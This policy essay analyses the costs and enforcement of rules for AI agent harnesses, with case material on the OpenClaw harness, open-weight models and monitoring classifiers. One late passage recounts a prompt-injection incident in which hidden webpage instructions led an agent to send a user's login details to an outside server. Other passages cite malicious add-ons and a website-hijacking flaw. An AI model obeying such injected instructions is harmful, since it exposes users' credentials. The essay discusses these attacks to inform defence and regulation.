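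With these safeguards, there is a reasonable case for monitoring for a short list of grave dangers, where alerts should be rare and missing one could lead to deaths. The case is much weaker for monitoring for a bookkeeping agent that exceeds its permissions. The provider would need software that constantly examines ordinary business documents, and the customer's bank could catch the problem more easily by refusing an unauthorized payment. It would be better for the provider to compare tool lists, because they normally contain no personal data.

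### Models that no provider runs

A provider can monitor only the models it runs, so it can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine. How much this weakens monitoring depends on how capable these models are and who can run them.

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its parameters were released on 4 November, and it will keep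 growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the strongest models in existence could be longer.

Running the best open-weight models privately is harder than downloading them. In September, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used a different measure and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the leading models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But that figure describes models that run in data centres. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, an earlier relative of K3.1 Pro, needs at least 64 specialised processors. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

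Most people who want a leading open-weight model will therefore rent it from a company that hosts it, or rent machines to run it on. Both kinds of provider could apply some of the cloud measures, but there are many hosts, some in countries whose regulators may not cooperate. A state-sponsored group can buy its own processors. For such a group, provider monitoring can keep a new capability under observation for roughly the length of the three-month gap.

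That is still useful if defenders can repair the most serious weaknesses in the meantime, but they may not have long. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. If an attacker ran the model on private machines to do this, no model provider or cloud company would see the requests.

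Many ordinary agents don't need a leading model. The freelance designer could run her script with a small open-weight model on her own computer, and it would probably read invoices well enough. Her old provider would notice only that she had stopped sending requests. The only company still able to check her payments would be her bank, which would continue to receive all of them.

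## Estimating the cost

Four numbers give a first estimate of what a year of code audits would cost:

*yearly cost of audits = developers covered × share audited × audits per year × price of one audit*

Suppose a law covers 10,000 harness developers and each audit costs $50,000. Auditing 2% of the developers four times a year would take 800 audits and cost $40 million. Auditing every developer at each of 50 yearly releases would take 500,000 audits and cost $25 billion, or 625 times as much. Covering all developers instead of 2% multiplies the cost by 50, and auditing each one 50 times a year instead of four multiplies it by another 12.5.

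There would also be too few auditors for the full scheme. The audit of the bookkeeping agent described earlier took two weeks. If an auditor works 46 weeks a year, 800 such audits would require about 35 auditors. Half a million would require about 21,700, or more than two full-time auditors for every developer.

### Replacing the assumptions

There is no census of harness developers. The nearest public counts are of software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, found 78,302 projects that appeared to be tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) and 16,165 code repositories that appeared to use them. They have not yet measured how many of these are false matches. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, started with 73,338 possible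 servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects that no other user had starred, and entries that weren't servers or had no clearly defined tools. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) contains 2,297 verified repositories.

The highest of these counts is 34 times the lowest, and none measures quite the right thing. A tool server is only one part of a harness. The count of 16,165 repositories is closer, but it includes repositories from people who only configured someone else's agent. It also misses private software such as the bookkeeping company's product, which no search of public code would find. The number is likely to grow, because AI makes this software easier to write. In Stein's data, 62% of new tool servers showed signs of AI help in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

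The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts companies instead. About 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees use AI. The Commission assumed that a third of them also develop it and that a tenth of those have high-risk systems, which gives 7,425 companies. That is close to 10,000, but partly by luck, since both fractions are guesses. The count also leaves out companies as small as the bookkeeping company.

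Release frequency is easier to check. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) analysed 9,273 past versions of 515 tool servers, an average of 18 each. MCP was about 20 months old when the study appeared, so the servers averaged at least roughly 11 versions a year. The bookkeeping company's fifty is high by comparison, but a whole harness has more parts that might need changing than a tool server.

Most official European prices date from 2021 and are now out of date. In its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission put the cost of verifying compliance at €3,000 to €7,500 per application, and of auditing a company's quality management system at €1,000 to €2,000 a day. At that daily rate, a two-week audit would cost €10,000 to €20,000. Someone who can find a hidden payment field in source code probably charges more than someone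 who checks procedures, so $50,000 is high but not absurd.

Much larger figures circulated at the same time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, breaks this down into €193,000 to €330,050 to set up a quality management system and go through the conformity assessment, then €71,400 a year. The higher setup figure plus one year of the annual cost comes to about €400,000. CEPS (2021), another think tank, considered the estimate too high. Critics quoted by Tech Monitor objected that it came from the medical devices sector and gave the maximum for a company starting from scratch. They called that case exceptional because most of the companies affected already had such systems. That may be true of medical device makers, but a five-person company selling a bookkeeping agent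 would probably be starting from scratch.

A study for the Commission, also from 2021, estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. That figure covers the developer's own work, such as record-keeping and human oversight, which continues even if the developer is never audited.

In 2025 the Commission repeated its original estimate for all high-risk systems of at most €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. Dividing the verification cost by 7,425 companies gives about €13,500 each, which is close to the price of the two-week audit. The comparison is crude because the verification estimate is four years older than the company count. It is also of little use for estimating the cost of independent audits, because most developers of systems with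 a listed high-risk use will assess themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that only biometric systems on that list need an outside assessor.

Even that limited demand has been hard to meet. By early 2026, no outside assessment body had been formally designated under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cited delays in appointing these bodies as one reason for changing the Act. The Commission estimated that applying the high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready would raise costs by about a third. A developer who needs a certificate before selling anything could also lose months of revenue while waiting for an assessor, and the formula leaves out that loss.

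| Term | Assumption | Value from the sources | How much the total varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 10,000 | 2,297 to 78,302 projects, or 7,425 companies | 34-fold across the project counts |
| Share audited | 2% or 100% | None, because officials choose it | 50-fold |
| Audits per year | 4 or 50 | About 11, if every release needs one | 12.5-fold between the two schemes |
| Price of one audit | $50,000 | €10,000 to €20,000 at 2021 rates | 5-fold between the lowest and highest |

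With 7,425 developers, 11 releases a year and €15,000 an audit, the sampled scheme would cost about €9 million and the full scheme about €1.2 billion. The full scheme's cost is about a twentieth of what it was before, but still more than a hundred times that of sampling. The total depends most on the share of releases audited, which an official can set without any research. The next biggest factor is the number of developers, which depends mainly on how the law defines a developer.

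### Registration and logs

The Commission expects registering a high-risk system to take 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per company. For 10,000 developers that comes to €1 million, which is small even compared with the cost of the sampled audits. But if each developer made 50 releases a year, and each release needed a new filing that took as long, registration would cost €50 million a year, more than the sampled audits. These comparisons treat a euro as a dollar, which is close enough for estimates this rough.

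Logging may be cheaper than it sounds. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, warn that keeping and processing records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank, but they give no price. Suppose the bookkeeping company's 2,000 customers each generate 100 tool calls a week, and each log entry takes 100 kilobytes. A year's entries would take up about a terabyte. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for another year would cost about $250.

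A large bank would pay far more, but the main expense is likely to be using the records. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that the records are spread among companies that do not share them, a problem that cheap storage does not solve.

### Monitoring and the people who review it

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are adopting agents faster than they are building ways to monitor them. Some of the figures they cite have a narrower meaning in the original sources.

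Stein reports that "action" tools, which let an agent edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads of tool servers because there was no record of how often agents called them. Download data existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein cautions that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. Action tools make up 36% of the tools that developers have published. The upward trend is still believable, and it means that monitoring only action tools would now save less. Doing so would have excluded nearly three quarters of the measured use in 2024, but only about a third in 2026.

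Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a fall from 23% to about 1% in the extra computing that Anthropic's classifiers need. These classifiers screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the original version added 23.7% to the computing needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage replacement. A probe that uses little computing reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to classifiers that use more. Anthropic calculates that this would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction, but compared with an intermediate design that was more accurate and needed more computing.

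If the bookkeeping company spent $100,000 a year on its model, the extra cost would fall from $23,700 to $1,000. But the company could not save this money alone, because only the provider can read a closed model's internal activity. Detecting an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a different task from detecting a person asking about nerve gas.

OpenAI's monitoring is a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' requests to GPT-6 Astra involve tools, "with significant compute cost". The overview gives no percentage, but an official would be unwise to budget only 1%.

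When software raises an alert, a person usually has to look at it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The same figure appears in Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a survey of 468 American analysts that began in December 2021, before AI agents were in common use. Tines sells software that automates such work. Its newer survey, *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), found burnout among 76% of respondents. *Addressing cybersecurity burnout in 2025*, from the security company Sophos, found fatigue or burnout among 76% of 5,000 IT and security staff in 17 countries.

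These surveys are decent evidence that analysts are overstretched, but alerts may not be the main reason. In the 2022 survey, 14% of analysts named understaffing as their biggest daily challenge, while only 7% named too many alerts.

In the earlier example of the bookkeeping company, a false alarm rate of 1.2% produced 2,400 mistaken alerts a week. Reviewing them at an assumed five minutes each would take 200 hours, the full working week of all five employees. At the Commission's rate of €40 an hour, that comes to about €416,000 a year, more than the cost of eight audits. If only one tool call in twenty were serious enough to check, the cost would fall to about €21,000 a year. Deciding which actions should trigger an alert would save the company far more than storing fewer logs.

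The regulator would need staff too. In 2025 the Commission expected to need 50 people to enforce the AI Act for at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more systems within large platforms. That is about seven systems per official, not counting hundreds of smaller systems that the same staff would supervise. At this ratio, 10,000 products would need about 1,500 officials, costing around €90 million a year at the Commission's figure of €60,000 each. Simple business products should need less attention, but even a fifth of that staff would add €18 million a year to the cost of the sampled scheme.

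### Who pays

The simplest rule would make each developer pay for its own audits. If the bookkeeping company charges each customer $20 a month, it earns $480,000 a year. One audit would cost about 10% of that revenue, four would cost 42%, and fifty would cost five times the total. At the same price, an audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.01% of it. The bigger company's harness might well take longer to audit, but it is very unlikely to take a thousand times longer.

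Many other costs do not shrink with the company either. A company has to read the law, write the documentation and set up the logs however few customers its product has. The Commission estimated that the documentation and information duties for a high-risk system cost about €8,000, and it accepts that smaller companies bear a disproportionate burden. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) adds that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the requirements. The automated checkers it examines are a cheaper way to find out which duties apply, but companies still have to pay for any audit.

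Charging developers directly would work especially badly with sampling, because each year 200 developers would owe $200,000 each and the other 9,800 would owe nothing. A small company might close because it was selected. If all 10,000 shared the $40 million equally, each would pay $4,000, which is $2 a year for each of the bookkeeping company's customers. A levy based on revenue would be fairer still. It would also let the regulator, instead of the companies, choose and pay the auditors. No levy could make the full scheme affordable, since it would cost $1,250 a year per customer for a product that sells for $240.

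Volunteers have no customers to share the cost with. A volunteer who had to pay even $4,000 to have a free harness audited would sensibly take the project down. People with copies could keep using them, but nobody would fix their faults. It would be better to charge the companies that sell products built on free software, or to pay for the audits from public funds. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, many small companies asked for subsidised assessments and clearer guidance, not necessarily for changes to the law.

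### Cheaper designs

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings. Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues, in work for the Partnership on AI, distinguish constrained agents, which use predefined tools and workflows, from unconstrained ones, which choose and combine tools as they go. The two approaches would treat the bookkeeping agent differently, because it is constrained but a mistake could empty a customer's account. An official mainly worried about serious losses should put it in a high tier despite its short list of tools.

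Officials could also repeat an audit only when a release made the previous audit's findings out of date. If three of each developer's fifty releases did so, auditing all 10,000 developers would cost $1.5 billion instead of $25 billion. That averages $150,000 per developer, which is still far too expensive for most small companies.

Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend sampling within the logs, and cite the network security practice of recording one packet of data in every thousand. If the bookkeeping company reviewed one in a thousand of its 200,000 weekly tool calls, it would look at 200. Sampling suits faults that repeat. A fault that affected 1% of calls would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of appearing in that sample. A single forged payment would have only a one in a thousand chance, so rare and serious actions need a check every time.

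Shared audits would save money where many developers use the same code. Suppose $30,000 of each $50,000 audit is spent on the framework and $20,000 on the developer's own layer, and the 10,000 developers use a total of 20 frameworks. Auditing every developer separately would cost $500 million, while auditing each framework and each developer's layer once would cost about $201 million. Stein's data suggest that tool use is also concentrated enough for shared audits to work. Servers from registered companies such as Stripe and Google supply about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. A shared audit would still have missed the optional payment field in the bookkeeping agent, because the company had written that tool itself.

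AI can now find many faults in code by itself, so automated checks could cover every release. At an assumed $100 per release, checking all 500,000 releases would cost $50 million a year. If each check produced one report that took a person an hour to assess, at about $40 an hour, the reviews would add $20 million. With the sampled audits, the total would be $110 million, or $11,000 per developer if divided equally. That would still be over 2% of the bookkeeping company's revenue.

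## Enforcing the rules against developers who do not cooperate

The cost estimates assume that developers will pay their share and let an auditor in. Some will refuse, and others won't know that the rules exist. Whether a regulator can act against them depends on how a breach would be discovered and what the developer has to lose. The table ranks five kinds of developer from easiest to hardest to reach.

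| Developer | How a breach would come to light | What sanction would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic company with customers, such as the bookkeeping company | A customer or bank complains, or a sampled audit finds the fault | A fine the company can pay, or an order to withdraw a release |
| Domestic company that uses its own harness only internally | An employee talks, or an outage or data leak becomes public | A fine, or an order to stop the agent handling personal data |
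| Foreign seller | Customers complain to their own regulator | A ban on local firms distributing the product or connecting to it |
| Open-source volunteers | Outside researchers read the code and publish its faults | Very little, apart from losing their place on a code host or the companies that build on their work |
| Individual with a private harness | Usually nobody notices until it harms someone else | Loss of a bank or model account, or prosecution if the harm is a crime |

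A company that uses a harness only internally is easy to punish but hard to monitor. Kiro's part in Amazon's outage, for example, became public two months later, when people familiar with the matter talked to a newspaper. Open-source volunteers are easier to monitor because anyone can read their code, but they may be harder to punish if they have no income from the software.

A regulator can reach a foreign seller that sells through local firms. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains that the Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, imposes duties on importers, distributors and authorised representatives as well as manufacturers. A regulator can therefore act against the distributor if the manufacturer does not respond. But a customer who downloads a harness directly from a foreign website may not deal with any distributor.

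### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, a free harness, in November 2025, and within a few months it had involved most of these groups. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read email, manage a calendar and send messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* points out that people can set up such agents without their IT department's oversight, and can run them entirely offline with a local model, where model providers can't monitor them.

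OpenClaw became a craze in China. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters one Friday in March to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. The big Chinese cloud companies offered their own versions. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw, and also charged to remove it for customers who changed their minds. One Shenzhen district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies. By April the project claimed more than three million users worldwide, according to *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

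Outside researchers found many of OpenClaw's security problems. Between 27 January and 1 February they identified more than 230 malicious add-ons posing as useful tools, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Another flaw let a malicious website take over an agent without the user doing anything. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory from March, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. Older copies therefore remained at risk until their owners updated them.

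A security notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, cites monitoring data showing more than 340,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet worldwide, and says that older versions accepted connections from any address by default. Anyone can find these copies by scanning the internet, so an authority could try to warn their owners. But a scan would miss a copy that was set up properly, including one used by a competent criminal.

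### What the authorities did

China's industry ministry warned about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database in early February, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). It advised organisations to check whether their copies were exposed and to control who could log in, but did not ban the software, as Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* reported. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority advised against using OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data. It reminded organisations that it could stop them processing personal data, raid their premises or fine them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*.

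China went further. On 10 March, its computer emergency centre warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). At about the same time, state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says that some notices banned it, even from personal phones on the office network, while others only required prior approval. Staff at several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

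Guidelines for everyone else followed on 22 March. They included recommendations that individuals run OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated environment and that cloud companies assess its security, along with advice for developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

Singapore gave similar advice in May without banning the software. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations to require a person's approval for payments and other serious actions, and to enforce this with system controls instead of relying on instructions to the model. The same distinction matters for the bookkeeping agent's rule against approvals.

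Most of these measures were advice to OpenClaw users. The bans applied to employees of the Chinese state and its companies, and the state could already give them orders. The bans may have kept OpenClaw off many government computers, but the notices were private, so outsiders can't tell how many offices complied.

They did not stop OpenClaw from spreading. On 12 March, Gordon reports, the AI company SenseTime announced that it had integrated its office assistant with OpenClaw. Local governments were still offering grants, so different parts of the Chinese state were working against each other. The Opinions of 8 May then gave China a general policy on agents but few binding rules.

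Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install but still did not turn on its sandbox for untrusted code automatically. The project's organisation changed more than the software's defaults. In February Steinberger announced plans for a non-profit foundation to take over the project, which would give authorities an organisation to contact.

### The deterrence sum

A developer who cared only about money would break a rule whenever:

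*chance of being caught × fine < cost of complying*

Suppose compliance costs $50,000 and the fine is $1 million, which is the maximum for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act. If the chance of being caught is below 5%, the expected fine is less than the cost of complying, because 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000. The sampled scheme in the cost estimates audited 2% of developers a year. If audits were the only way to get caught, the expected fine would be $20,000. The regulator would need either a fine of $2.5 million or enough complaints from customers and banks to raise the chance of being caught above 5%.

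To fine a foreign seller, a regulator must notice the breach, prove who was responsible and collect the money from another country. The seller may escape at any of these steps. If the regulator's chances of success are 50%, 40% and 20%, the combined chance is only 4%, which makes the expected payment on a $1 million fine $40,000.

Raising a fine doesn't add any deterrence for someone who couldn't pay the smaller one. Suppose the bookkeeping company has $200,000, and the law protects its owners' personal property, as it usually does. The company can lose at most $200,000, whether the official fine is $1 million or $10 million. If complying costs $50,000, the company saves money on average by breaking the rule unless the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. The freelance designer might have $20,000, so she would lose less by breaking the rule than by complying, even if the regulator were certain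 to catch her. If nobody can identify a developer, the expected fine is zero.

Making compliance cheaper would help more with small companies. If compliance cost the bookkeeping company $4,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold would fall from 25% to 2%, which the sampled audits would just reach. An order to stop selling would also affect the company, however little it had saved. At the assumed price of $20 a month per customer, it would lose $40,000 in revenue for each month off the market.

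The calculation also assumes the developer knows about the breach. The programmer who added the optional payment field did not realise it broke the company's promise, so a fine could have helped only by making the company check its work more carefully beforehand.

### Pressure through other people

When a developer has little to fear from a fine, a regulator may be able to put pressure on someone the developer depends on.

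A code host such as GitHub, or an app store, can remove a harness from public view. By 2 March, GitHub users had made about 47,700 copies of OpenClaw's code, so removing the original would have achieved little and could have cut people off from security fixes. In the United States, an order to take down a whole harness would also face the free speech arguments that apply to encryption code. Removal is more useful against malicious add-ons, because even anonymous authors need a registry to distribute their add-ons, and the registry's operators can delete them.

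Governments can act faster as customers than as regulators. A ministry can refuse to buy or use an unaudited agent without proving that its developer broke a rule. China's notices to its own offices worked similarly. Such refusals give companies that want public contracts a strong reason to cooperate, but they have no effect on the designer or anyone else who sells nothing to the state.

Cutting off platform access would affect more people, since even a private harness usually needs an account on some platform. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export control directive aimed at foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If a government can get two leading models suspended, it can presumably get one customer's account closed. The customer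 could then switch to an open-weight model, as at least one OpenClaw user did after Anthropic's restrictions in April. But switching models wouldn't help the designer if her bank rejected payments from her script, and a bank is harder to replace than a model.

Insurance could help with developers who can't pay for the harm they cause. If the law required the bookkeeping company to carry $1 million of cover, its customers could recover far more than the $200,000 it owns. The insurer would also have a reason to ask about the company's permission rules, though not to pay for a full audit. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected annual loss is $10,000. An audit that halved the risk would save the insurer $5,000, a tenth of the audit's cost. The insurer would probably settle for a questionnaire and some automated checks.

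When victims can sue, the state doesn't have to find every developer in advance, because victims look for the developer who harmed them. Goemans and colleagues note that existing laws on product liability, data protection and consumer protection often make the provider of a system responsible for some of its risks. But the victim still has to identify the developer, prove what went wrong and hope that the developer can pay. Good run records would help the victim prove what went wrong. Even if a court ruled against the designer, her savings wouldn't cover a large loss.

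Employees may be the best source of information about harnesses that companies use only internally. They are more likely to report a fault if they are protected from dismissal. Goemans and colleagues cite two existing measures, California's law on large model developers and a reporting tool run by the European Commission. Such protection works best in a large company, because in a company of five the owner could easily guess who had talked.

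### Open-source maintainers under the Cyber Resilience Act

Fining volunteers could lead them to take down software that many companies use. The Cyber Resilience Act tries to avoid this by placing most of its duties on whoever makes money from the software. It covers software that people download or install. Software regularly falls outside its scope if people only use it remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The bookkeeping agent would therefore come under the Act if customers installed it, but probably not if they used it through a website.

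The Act would treat the people around a free harness like OpenClaw differently according to their role:

| Role | Status | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes code but does not control releases | Outside the Act | None | None |
| Publishes the harness free of charge as an individual | Outside the Act | None | None |
| Supports it as a non-profit foundation, while companies build on it | Probably a "steward" | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, and reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | None |
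| Sells an installable product built on it | Manufacturer | Security requirements, risk assessment, regular testing, reporting and usually at least five years of support | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The steward category applies only to organisations, according to OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must hand over its security policy if an authority gives reasons for requesting it. But the European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) exempts stewards from fines for any breach, and the recitals add that member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. The wording first published left the paragraph with the largest fines out of this exemption, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*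 (2025) added it.

Maintainers need to know when they would become manufacturers. Under the guidance that Orrick summarises, charging for the software makes someone a manufacturer, as does requiring users' personal data for any purpose other than improving security or compatibility. A donation link does not, even if donations exceed the project's costs, unless donating is in practice the price of access. Selling support separately doesn't either. A volunteer can apply most of these tests without a lawyer, but would need one to apply a threshold based on added capability.

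Companies that build on open-source software must choose components carefully, because their own products must meet the requirements in full. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component should tell its maintainers and give them details of any fix it has made, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. Commercial manufacturers therefore do much of the checking and share the results with volunteer maintainers for free.

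This arrangement suits an agent framework that most people encounter inside a commercial product better than it suits OpenClaw, which people also download directly, with no manufacturer in between. If the foundation refused to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox by default, an authority could request documents and cooperation but could not fine it. Private lawsuits may not make up for the lack of fines. Maris (2025), a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, thought that manufacturers probably couldn't sue stewards over noncompliant code under European liability law, but was unsure about national law.

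The compromise is also largely untested. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The reporting duty covers products already on sale, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The Act deals only with cybersecurity, so an agent that misunderstands its user and deletes an inbox might not breach it. Even so, the compromise is a good starting point for harnesses because it gives officials an organisation to contact and early notice of serious flaws, lets volunteers keep publishing, and applies the large fines to companies that earn money from the software.

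### Careful developers and dangerous ones

The strongest objection to all these rules is that dangerous developers would ignore them. The bookkeeping company would register, keep records and pay for its audits, but the state-sponsored group that built an attack system around Claude Code would do none of this. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that regulating organisations works poorly where development is decentralised. They add that licensing can favour established companies and that compliance can become a formality. Strict rules could increase the danger if small companies closed and their customers switched to unaudited scripts.

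But ordinary products can also cause a lot of harm, and attackers can exploit them. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a webpage. An agent visiting the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. A regulator might never find the attacker, but the developer of an ordinary commercial agent is much easier to find and could stop the agent from sending login details to unfamiliar servers. In such cases, rules for careful developers protect their customers from attackers who ignore the rules.

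It isn't clear how the total harm divides between ordinary products and deliberate attacks. Known incidents are a biased sample because customers complain about failed products, while spies try to hide successful intrusions. One attack on a power grid could also do more harm than thousands of misdirected payments.

Even if ordinary products cause most of the harm, the rules have to prevent more harm than they cost. They would cost the bookkeeping company $50,000 a year, or $25 for each of its 2,000 customers, which is slightly more than a month's subscription. Preventing one misdirected $50,000 payment a year across all of them would cover that. An agent that summarises meetings probably wouldn't cause enough damage to justify the same expense.

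Goemans and colleagues would strengthen the defenses around whatever people who will never cooperate might attack or need. Their example is the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers with robust screening. Banks could similarly check that a new account number belongs to the supplier named on the invoice. That would catch many forged payments, whether they came from a registered agent, a private script or a criminal's own harness.
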